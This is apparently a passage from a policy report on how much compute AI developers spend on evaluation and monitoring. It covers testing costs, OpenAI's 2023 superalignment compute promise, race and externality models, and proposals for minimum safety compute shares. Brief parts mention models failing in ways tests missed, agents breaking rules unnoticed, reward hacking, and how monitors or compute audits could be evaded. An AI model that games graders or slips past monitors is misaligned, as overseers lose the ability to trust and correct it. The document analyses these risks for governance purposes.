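OpenAI doesn't report the compute for these simulations, but list prices allow a rough estimate of their cost. Suppose each conversation has the average length in Anthropic's sample, and a second model of the same price reads it and writes a 500-token verdict. At the prices of Claude Fable 5.2, generating and grading would each cost about $0.18 per conversation, or $0.36 in total. OpenAI's cost would be lower than the list price.

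If a failure occurs with probability q in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For this to reach 95%, n has to be about 3/q.

| Frequency of failure | Conversations needed | Cost at $0.36 each | Relative to $100 million of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $1,080 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | $216,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $10.8 million | 11% |

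The middle row is the limit that OpenAI gives for its method. Failures at the rate in the last row would still matter for a service with a billion conversations a day, because they would happen 100 times daily. The table's figures also depend on the grader detecting every failure. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, a search through 30 million conversations would produce 3,000 false alarms and about three real cases.

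Simulating agents takes more work because their tools are simulated too, since letting a test agent use live systems could be dangerous. OpenAI used 120,000 records of its employees' coding agents to simulate the internal use of GPT-5.5, with another language model simulating the tools. If each simulation cost as much as the coding agent in the earlier example ($7.44), all 120,000 would cost about $890,000, plus the compute for the simulated tools.

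For very rare failures, OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests, in which it looks for problems directly instead of waiting for them to appear in ordinary traffic. In such tests, people's time may cost more than compute. Testers spent 1,700 hours on Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers, which would cost $170,000 at $100 an hour. Their 198,000 queries would cost about $35,000 if they were as long as Anthropic's average exchange.

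More compute for existing tests doesn't help with behaviour that only appears under new conditions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. A developer therefore does best to keep part of its testing budget for tests it can only design after watching the model work.

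### What outside evaluators can afford

A university group with a grant can afford standard benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues had funding from several foundations and free credits from OpenAI to test its models. A full index run costs about $10,000, so an outside group could repeat many of a developer's capability tests, though probably not on every version of a model.

Investigating misbehaviour can cost far more. METR used $400,000 of compute to investigate the Hugging Face attack, ten times the total cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Three people did the work on OpenAI's premises over six days, so the compute cost about $67,000 per day. METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free credits and used them here. Free credits make an expensive investigation possible without a fee, but they leave the evaluator dependent on the developer for compute.

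For simulated deployment, access to data is a bigger obstacle than money. Replaying 100,000 conversations would cost $36,000 by the estimate above, but outsiders can't use a developer's private traffic. OpenAI tested a substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat estimates were still useful because they were often within a factor of three of the real rate and predicted which of two models behaved better more often than chance would.

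Outside evaluators can solve the access problem by working inside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that would do this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Reviewing existing tests should take less compute than building and running a separate set, and it may reveal weaknesses that repeating the same tests would miss.

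The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps developers comply with the European Union's AI Act. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Developers that sign it agree to have independent external evaluators test their models, according to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

A developer is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a suitably qualified evaluator. If only a handful of organisations have the staff and compute to test frontier models, the second exemption could let some models reach the market without an outside test, even though their developers have kept to the code.

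## OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute, and the effect of competition

The European code depends on developers choosing to sign it. OpenAI made a more specific voluntary commitment in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of its compute to research on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announces a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. It first says OpenAI is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", and later commits "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. OpenAI called the new team its main research bet but expected many teams to contribute. Leike said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment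 Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Only part of the 20% would have gone to evaluation. The team wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it at very large scale. Along the way, it planned to search automatically for bad behaviour, train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods detected them, and use AI systems to help judge the outputs of other AI systems.

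### What 20% could have meant

OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's total as it added chips. The timing was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

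The table shows how much these readings differ if OpenAI's compute starts at 100 units a year in July 2023 and doubles every year.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 2 units a year, then 14 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

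Even on the most generous reading, the promise amounts to about 5% of OpenAI's compute over the whole period. If total compute tripled every year instead, the share would be 2%.

### What the team received

Kahn spoke to six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra between budgets, but its leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The refusals are evidence that the team wanted more compute than it got. Without them, the shortfall might only have meant that a team of about 25 people had no use for so many chips.

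Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as CNN (2024) reported. OpenAI confirmed that it was dissolving the team and moving its members into other research groups, which it said would help it reach the same goals.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then posted a longer answer, saying that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They also said they did not know when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for releases, and "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines" (reproduced in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher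 claims*). This was a commitment about time and did not address Leike's complaint about compute.

That summer, US senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour the 20% promise, and OpenAI answered that it did. On 1 August 2024, in a post that NDTV reproduces, Altman described it as a commitment of "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

Altman's version is easier to meet because it covers all safety efforts, so work on existing products could count towards it. The 2023 announcement described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. But it never reserved the compute for a single team, which supports OpenAI on that point. Altman also left out "secured to date", which makes the promise sound like a share of OpenAI's current compute. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still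 keep the promise if it always meant to use most of the compute in the last year.

Internal politics and a promise that nobody had defined may explain the episode as much as competition does. Leike's remark about products supports the view that competition hurts safety work. But five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman, who was soon back in charge. The team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

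### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) gives the best-known formal argument that competition reduces precautions.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

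Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all have chosen the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which gives

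s = μ/(en),

or full safety if that is more than 1. The table applies this formula, and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if no capabilities are known | If each team knows its own | If all are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

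In the model, more enmity between teams always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. The danger is also greater when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing, because a leader with a close rival has a reason to cut corners on safety. Disclosing how much each team spends on safety could reduce the danger, but the model doesn't cover that.

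For evaluation compute, μ is the most useful part of the model. It compares the variation in capabilities with the compute needed for full safety, so a safeguard that uses less compute raises μ. If differences in capability are worth up to 100% of a developer's compute and full safety takes 20%, μ is 5. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and all capabilities known, the chance of disaster is then 39%. If full safety took only 1%, μ would be 100 and the chance would fall to 2.5%. In this model, work like Anthropic's on its misuse classifiers saves compute and also leaves rivals less to gain by skipping the safeguard.

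These percentages are not forecasts. The model covers a single race with one winner and leaves out customers, regulators and any accident smaller than a disaster. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, which is false for much of what counts as evaluation.

### Two firms choosing an overhead

A smaller example shows the same pressure in an ordinary market. Two firms split sales of $180 million a month equally. Each spends $40 million a month on inference for its research, plus either 20% of that amount ($8 million) or 5% ($2 million) on monitoring. A firm's agents do an average of $9 million of damage a month with 20% monitoring and $30 million with 5%. The firm bears a third of the damage and outsiders bear the rest. If the firms choose differently, the one with less monitoring develops its products faster and takes $5 million of sales from the other. When both choose 20%,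 each has sales of $90 million and pays $40 million for inference, $8 million for monitoring and $3 million for damage, leaving a profit of $39 million.

| Overheads chosen | Profit of firm A | Profit of firm B | Damage to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 20% | $39 million | $39 million | $12 million |
| A 5%, B 20% | $43 million | $34 million | $26 million |
| Both 5% | $38 million | $38 million | $40 million |

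Whatever B does, A earns $4 million more by choosing 5%, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose 5%, although each would earn more if both chose 20%.

If monitoring had no effect on sales, a firm would earn $39 million with the higher overhead and $38 million with the lower one, so it would choose the higher one out of self-interest. Competition would reverse that choice if it shifted just over $1 million in sales.

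The result also depends on who pays for the damage. Cutting the overhead saves a firm $6 million and protects or wins $5 million of sales, but adds $21 million of damage. A firm that paid for more than 11/21 (about 52%) of the damage would choose the 20% overhead whatever its rival did.

### When the damage falls on others

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this problem. They argue that AI is making work cheap to produce, while checking it still takes scarce human time. A firm skips a check that costs more than the firm itself expects to lose from a failure, and everyone else bears the rest of the risk, which economists call an externality.

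Their formula for its size is

X = (1 − τ)(1 − v)L,

where L is the amount of work agents do, v is the share that firms can afford to verify, and τ is how closely the agents follow human intentions. Suppose agents do 1,000 hours of work, firms verify 60% of it, and τ is 0.9. Then X is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 hours. If the work grows tenfold and the verified share falls to 30%, X rises to 700 hours.

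The argument holds for only some checks. Suppose a task has a 1% chance of a failure that costs $100,000, of which the firm would bear $20,000. A check that catches every failure is then worth $200 per task to the firm and $1,000 to society. The firm will buy the check without encouragement if it costs less than $200, and nobody should buy it if it costs more than $1,000. The argument applies only between those prices, where the check is worth buying for society but not for the firm. Some of the problem therefore disappears as automated checks get cheaper, because the firm will buy those that fall below $200.

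Catalini and colleagues foresee this reply. As compute gets cheaper, they expect firms to replace human reviewers with AI, but an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. Suppose the firm in the example believes that a $20 automated check catches 80% of failures. Adding a $500 human check then seems worth only $40 to the firm and $200 to society, so skipping it looks right. If the automated check actually catches only 20%, the human check is worth $800 to society, but the firm doesn't know it should consider adding one.

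AI models do share blind spots. In Iyengar's study of maths answers, at least six of eight AI judges accepted the same wrong answer in a third of cases. But Catalini and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that the penalty for shared errors is very large, and they don't estimate X for any real economy. Their argument is mainly about human time, so it doesn't imply that developers should spend a larger share of their compute on checking. If the blind spots are shared, giving the same checker more compute would achieve little.

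The clearest example of damage to others is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's tests. Members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Altman that OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days and that the incident could have serious implications for national security. OpenAI also paid part of the cost, including, by outside estimates, millions of dollars of compute for the investigation. Nobody has published the victims' losses, so it is unknown whether OpenAI bore more than half of the damage.

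### Evaluation that competition rewards

Much checking helps developers build better models, although the race model and the two-firm example both treat it as a burden. A developer that grades answers badly in reinforcement learning gets a worse model, and its customers can go elsewhere. Catalini and colleagues make this point themselves, calling verification a production technology and increasingly a firm's most defensible one.

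The incentives in the two-firm example change if the extra $6 million goes to better graders instead of monitoring. In this version there is no damage to account for, and the firm with the better graders takes $10 million of sales from its rival. If both spend $2 million, each earns $48 million. A firm that raises its spending to $8 million while its rival doesn't earns $52 million and leaves the rival with $38 million. Both therefore spend $8 million and earn $42 million each. Here competition pushes spending on evaluation above the level the firms would have agreed on, and their customers get better products.

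What matters, then, is who gains from a check and who pays for it.

| Evaluation | Who gains most | Who pays | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading in reinforcement learning | The developer and its customers | The developer | More |
| Code review sold as a service | The customer | The customer | More |
| Capability tests before release | The developer and its customers | The developer | More |
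| Monitoring of the developer's own agents | The developer and outsiders | The developer | Less, unless incidents are costly to the developer |
| Filters against weapons misuse | The public | The developer, and users with harmless requests that the filter blocks | Less |

The measured cases fit the upper rows well. Grading took more than a third of the chip-hours in the medical rubric runs, and DeepSeek probably used most of its compute on checking when it searched for proofs of the hardest problems. In the earlier code review example, a customer who chooses to buy a review from Anthropic pays a higher overhead, even on a large change, than the roughly 20% for OpenAI's monitoring. However, list prices include a profit margin, and Anthropic doesn't say how many customers buy reviews.

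The lower rows are harder to test. Anthropic greatly reduced the compute used by its weapons filters, as a company under pressure to save compute would try to do, but the reduction did not weaken the protection. Competition may have helped by making an efficient filter more valuable. The more worrying possibility is that nobody builds a safeguard because it would always need too much compute, and a safeguard that was never built would have no published overhead.

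The upper rows also have a weakness, because customers reward companies for fixing the faults they can see. A grader that teaches a model to write working code improves sales, but a grader that prefers flattering answers might too. A customer may never notice that an agent got the right result by breaking a rule. Competition can therefore increase the compute used for grading without improving the part of grading that oversight depends on.

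Competition also discourages firms from sharing what they learn from checking. Catalini and colleagues expect a firm with a long record of past failures to check new work more cheaply than a newcomer can. This advantage gives the firm a reason to keep checking, but also to keep its record private, so other firms may repeat mistakes it has already found.

### Squeezed time and squeezed compute

The strongest reports of competitive pressure on testing are about the time allowed for it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model, whereas a tester of GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its process more efficient. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had also rushed GPT-4o through its safety tests a year earlier.

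Shorter testing doesn't necessarily use less compute. A set of automated tests that takes 10,000 chip-hours runs for about four days on 100 chips, or ten hours on 1,000. OpenAI could have used more compute to test o3 than GPT-4 and still finished much sooner, so these reports don't show that the share of compute used for evaluation fell.

However, extra chips can't replace the work that people have to do in sequence. Suppose testers also need 15 days to read transcripts, follow up on surprises and design new tests. The whole evaluation then takes about 19 days with 100 chips and a little over 15 with 1,000. If managers allow five days, the larger cluster still finishes its tests, but the people complete less than a third of their work. The work they skip is mostly the search for unexpected behaviour. Anthropic's paid testers needed 30 hours to find the one serious flaw in its latest weapons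 filters, and a tester with less time might have reported none.

The superalignment team had the opposite problem, with four years for its work but too few chips. A later deadline would not have let it run experiments that needed a large cluster. A developer could therefore report a large share of compute for evaluation and still rush its tests, or test for months with hardly any compute. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, similarly argued about the 2026 pause that a laboratory should get enough time to meet a safety bar rather than a fixed delay, according to The Next Web.

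### Who paid for monitoring in August 2026

When OpenAI announced its 20% monitoring overhead in August 2026, a spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web. Since the monitoring covers internal research, there was no particular customer to bill. OpenAI's investors pay for it, and its researchers have fewer chips for other work. OpenAI was already losing money and had said it didn't expect to make a profit before 2030.

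OpenAI increased its precautions and delayed some training, although Anthropic had not paused. Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum". OpenAI's actions count against the simplest version of the race argument, which predicts that a developer will cut its precautions as far as its rivals do.

The decision counts less against the two-firm example. In that example, a firm monitors more if it expects to bear most of the damage, and OpenAI had just had an incident that brought it a large bill, bad publicity and questions from Congress. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which would make another incident more expensive. The decision suggests that a developer will pay for monitoring after a costly failure. It is doubtful that OpenAI would have paid as much beforehand, since it had left some of its agents unmonitored until then. Andrew Freedman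 of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but said that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

Anthropic took a different position that month. Citing a 186-page risk report, it argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. The statement alone is weak evidence of whether competition influenced Anthropic's position, because a developer in a race would have good reason to say this while its closest rival had paused, and a developer with adequate safeguards would say it too. Anthropic did already check its agents' actions and transcripts automatically, and OpenAI's pause was partly a response to OpenAI's own problems.

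### Calls to slow down together

By August, the laboratories had also signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

This is better evidence of competitive pressure than the 2023 promise, whether or not OpenAI broke it. A company that could slow down without losing ground would have little need to ask its rivals to slow down too. In the two-firm example, an agreement to devote 20% of compute to monitoring makes each firm $1 million a month better off. But either firm can then gain $4 million by secretly going back to 5%, so neither has much reason to trust the agreement unless it can check the other's compute.

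The calls for a slowdown have less flattering explanations. A shared slowdown could protect the leading companies from newer competitors, and asking for one carries little risk if nobody expects it to happen. The calls were also for slower development, which doesn't guarantee more checking. A laboratory could wait three months between models, giving its testers more time, and use all the chips this freed to serve customers.

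## Proposals to fix a minimum share for safety

A slowdown guarantees more checking only if companies must use some of the freed compute for it. Several researchers have therefore proposed rules for how companies divide their resources, usually with a minimum share for safety. Most of these rules cover safety research in general, which includes more than evaluation, and their percentages are shares of different totals.

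### A third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It describes this amount as comparable to funding for capabilities. A one-third share for safety would equal the share for capabilities if capabilities also got a third and other work, such as product development, got the rest.

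The researchers argued mainly that safety was neglected, with only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications on the subject. They also expected being unprepared to do far more harm than preparing too early, and argued that training bigger models would not solve the main safety problems. These reasons don't support one-third in particular, and the researchers gave no calculation for that figure.

The money would cover nine areas of research. Two of them, testing models for dangerous capabilities and testing whether models would use them, are clearly evaluation. Others, such as making models robust in new situations, may involve little evaluation. The researchers argue that better tests are worth paying for because they would allow developers to use smaller safety margins. Developers need large margins now because existing tests can reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out.

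A company could also spend a third of its budget on safety while giving safety less than a third of its compute. Suppose it spends $600 million on research compute and $300 million on staff. It could meet the target with $150 million of safety staff and $150 million of safety compute, which is 25% of its compute spending.

### Floors, caps and audited accounts

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed minimum shares of compute in *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, a share small enough to do little harm if a company used it all for capabilities instead. The group wants the full limits in place by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, a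 milestone it calls Automated Coder.

The proposal would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from work done with their safety compute, to stop them passing off capabilities research as safety research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant to their newest models. Publication would also be a problem for monitoring, because a monitor's records contain confidential work and its instructions could help someone evade it. Auditors could approve exceptions to the publication requirement.

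In November, Larsen and Dean proposed limiting capabilities research instead. In their example, the sample company described earlier cuts capabilities from 66% of its compute to 20%. Both figures include a little compute for customer service whose output the company also uses for training.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with output used in training | 2% | 1% |
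| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The classifiers' share nearly triples, mainly because there is more customer traffic to screen. The classifiers add 19% to the compute for serving customers before the change and 21% after it, so each conversation gets about as much checking as before. The larger change is in research, where work other than capabilities rises from 6% of compute to 37%. That is more than Bengio and colleagues asked for, although the plan sets no minimum for that work.

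Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI that does AI research) by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to set up a more durable policy.

Any such rule needs reliable accounts of how a company uses its chips. Their scheme for producing them has four steps:

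1. The company logs every job with its chip-hours, its owner and, where relevant, the model and data.
2. AI systems and people classify the jobs as capabilities research or something else. The company converts different chips to a common unit and estimates its idle compute.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities.
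4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

They want companies to publish the figures in documents where misreporting has legal consequences. The first would be the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and financial reports could follow.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every rule for slowing AI development needs accounts like these. A company can break almost any such rule by misleading auditors about the chips they can see or by using chips they don't know about. It could also evade a monitoring requirement by monitoring every agent in its declared data centres and running others unmonitored elsewhere.

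The accounts would still be imprecise. Larsen and Dean say that companies that tried hard could get around their basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company whose capabilities work is capped at 15% could use 21% without detection. An error of that size would also make a 5% minimum for safety unenforceable.

### A quarter of compute at a set capability level

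A third proposal would take effect once models are more capable. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks companies to commit to devoting 25% of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a larger share as capabilities increase further. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and ptd cites an estimate of 210 for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

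The 25% comes from nuclear power, where ptd finds that safety often makes up 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs. The trigger comes from comparing AI attacks with Chernobyl, which cost about $700 billion. ptd puts the most damaging AI attack so far, the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. If danger doubles with every five ECI points, going from the midpoint of $4.5 billion to $700 billion takes 7.3 doublings, or 36 points. Adding 36 to Astra's 169 gives the trigger of 205.

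The trigger is very sensitive to that doubling rate, which ptd calls heavily simplified and inaccurate. If danger doubled every ten points, the trigger would be 242, far beyond the level of top experts. If it doubled every three, the trigger would be 191. The Binance theft is also a doubtful starting point, because Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews, as well as the hijacking of an AI tool.

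The nuclear comparison supports 25% only weakly. According to ptd, the 20% to 30% range is a lower bound, so its midpoint is not a typical figure. It is also a share of plant construction costs, and much of that share pays for physical protection such as containment and emergency cooling. The closest equivalents for an AI company are isolated test environments and computer security, which can be expensive without using much compute.

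The share of a nuclear plant's cost that goes to safety is a result of safety rules. A regulator requires the plant to withstand certain accidents, and the owner pays whatever that costs. An owner who finds a cheaper way to meet the same standard can spend less, which a fixed 25% share would not allow.

Chip design is a closer match for evaluation, and a much larger share of the work goes to checking. Industry surveys commonly find that verification, or checking that a design meets its specification, takes more than half of a project's time. Designers check so much because a manufactured chip is hard to patch, and making a new version to fix a serious fault can take months and cost millions of dollars.

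This figure also can't be converted directly into a share of compute, because it measures time, mostly engineers' time. No law sets it, and the chip company bears the losses from its own mistakes, whereas some of an AI company's mistakes would mainly hurt other people. Chip design therefore shows that a high share can be normal, but nuclear power is the better example of why a company might need a rule.

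The next table applies the proposed minimums to Larsen and Dean's sample company before any reallocation. The company uses 68 of every 100 units of compute for research. The first row assumes that the company divides its research budget the same way as its compute.

| Minimum | Percentage of | Units for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, one-third | research budget | 23 |
| AI Futures Project, starting level of 5% | all compute | 5 |
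| AI Futures Project, full level of 25% | all compute | 25 |
| ptd, 25% | all compute | 25 |
| ptd, 25%, if it covers only research | research compute | 17 |

Anthropic's reported 6% of research compute would be 4 units on this scale. Every proposal except the starting level would require at least four times as much.

ptd calls the proposal obviously not enough for models so close to the level of top experts. Its purpose is to get companies to accept a specific commitment with a specific trigger, which stricter rules could later build on.

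### Who should give up the compute

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to examine whether extra compute for safety should come from serving customers or from capabilities research. The model covers one laboratory's progress from the Automated Coder milestone to AI that beats top experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50% of compute going to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers.

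The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, roughly the chance of it happening in a given month, has two parts. State risk builds up for as long as the laboratory stays at a capability level, and step risk comes from each increase in capability. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both:

hazard = (state risk + step risk) × e^(−S).

If H is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is

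P = 1 − e^(−H).

At full speed H is 1.39 and P is 75%.

A regulator divides the compute to make P as low as possible, subject to two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. No capability milestone can arrive more than 12 months late, a limit that represents the risk that a rival might overtake the laboratory.

If the compute comes from serving customers, they get less service, but every new capability arrives on time. If it comes from capabilities research, progress slows, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each dangerous level. But the laboratory is also exposed to state risk for longer, and customers wait longer for better models.

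Gan assumes that the value of service rises with the square root of customers' compute. An 11.5% loss of value therefore corresponds to cutting their compute to 0.885², or 78%, of its original level. Customers' share of total compute falls from 45% to 35.2%, and the share for safety research rises from 5% to about 14.8%. With more of the safety compute also spent early, when the knowledge it produces can reduce more of the later danger, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%.

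Gan also runs the model with a full-speed risk of 25%, which the policy lowers to 14%. The policy removes about half of the hazard in both cases, reducing H from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. Allowing cuts to capabilities research as well would improve the result by less than one percentage point.

Taking compute from research can remove more or less hazard per unit of lost service than taking it from customers, depending mainly on what happens to the research chips after the 18 months. If all of them can then serve customers, delay loses a lot of service, and taking compute from customers removes more hazard per unit (0.084, against 0.062 for research). If none of them can, delay loses little service, and taking compute from research removes 0.111. Research is also the better source if it starts with more than about 64% of compute. Larsen and Dean's sample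 company is close to that level, and Gan calculates from one laboratory's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

Gan's model also gives a rough check on Larsen and Dean's cap. It assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute and that total compute doubles every six months. Halving the share for capabilities research then delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months. By the same formula, cutting the share from 66% to 15% would delay it by about nine months if the company would otherwise also have finished in 18 months, which is reasonably close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year.

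### What Gan's result depends on

The 75% comes from an illustrative example in which the AI Futures Project also supposed that a system of risk limits could reduce the danger to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The model therefore assumes that safety research works and can't be used as evidence that it does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses much of the same baseline, describes its numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of catastrophe risk.

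A second assumption decides how much extra compute helps. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, for example because the laboratory learns from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share for safety, s, so the speed of learning relative to the starting point is

y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/5%).

At 14.8%, y is 1.36, so nearly three times as much safety compute produces knowledge only 36% faster. The table shows the effect of changing only the half in the model. It assumes that safety gets a constant 14.8%, with no extra spending early on.

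| Learning that needs no dedicated compute | Faster learning at 14.8% | Reduction in hazard at month 18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 67% |
| Half, as Gan assumes | 36% | 43% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

Nobody has measured the figure in the first column, and it largely determines whether a minimum share is worth having.

The model also assumes that the danger ends when the period does, that safety knowledge never goes out of date, and that the regulator can see and enforce how the laboratory uses its compute. In the model, progress in safety depends on safety's share of compute, not on the amount. If the amount mattered, the laboratory's safety work would speed up as its total compute doubled every six months, even if safety's share stayed at 5%.

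Gan's model treats safety as research, which is its main limitation when applied to evaluation compute. Knowledge gained in the first month still reduces danger in the eighteenth, whereas a monitor protects only the work it is watching at the time. Gan's reason for spending early therefore doesn't apply to monitoring, which a laboratory needs most when its AI models are most capable.

### Graders, monitors and relabelled work

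A minimum or a cap also needs a definition of what counts. In Larsen and Dean's scheme, capabilities research includes training more capable models and any internal inference done for that purpose. Most grading of rollouts would therefore be capabilities research, as it is in Anthropic's count. Filters that screen customers' conversations for misuse have their own category.

Tests are harder to classify. The scheme treats them as internal inference, which a company then divides according to whether the work has significant effects on capabilities. A test that helps decide whether to release a model could count as safety, but it could also count as capabilities research if engineers use the results to plan the next training run. Monitors of the company's own agents are also hard to classify. The company would log them as monitoring, but the published totals have a category only for monitors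 that check for misuse.

These distinctions could make a large difference to the share a company reports. Suppose grading takes 10% of the sample company's capabilities research, or 6.4% of all its compute. If the company relabelled its graders as safety monitors, its reported research outside capabilities would rise from 4% to 10.4% of all compute without any new work.

The relabelling might not look like fraud. A model that watches reinforcement learning for cheating is a monitor, but it is also a grader if the company feeds its verdicts into the reward. The log fields that Larsen and Dean list record whether ordinary inference feeds into training, but not whether monitoring does. Adding a field for this would help. The log does record which jobs a monitor watches, so an auditor could at least find the monitors attached to training runs and ask how the company uses their verdicts.

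Reviewing 30 random projects would expose large-scale relabelling but could miss smaller amounts. The scheme picks projects in proportion to their compute, so if 10% of the supposedly harmless compute is really capabilities research, a given disclosure has a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If the share is 1%, the chance is 26%, although at least one would almost certainly appear over a year of fortnightly disclosures. The auditor would still have to recognise the project from its description.

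Companies could also move work to outside firms. Such a firm might pay to use a company's model as an ordinary customer, generate training data with it and sell the data back to the company. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customers' use.

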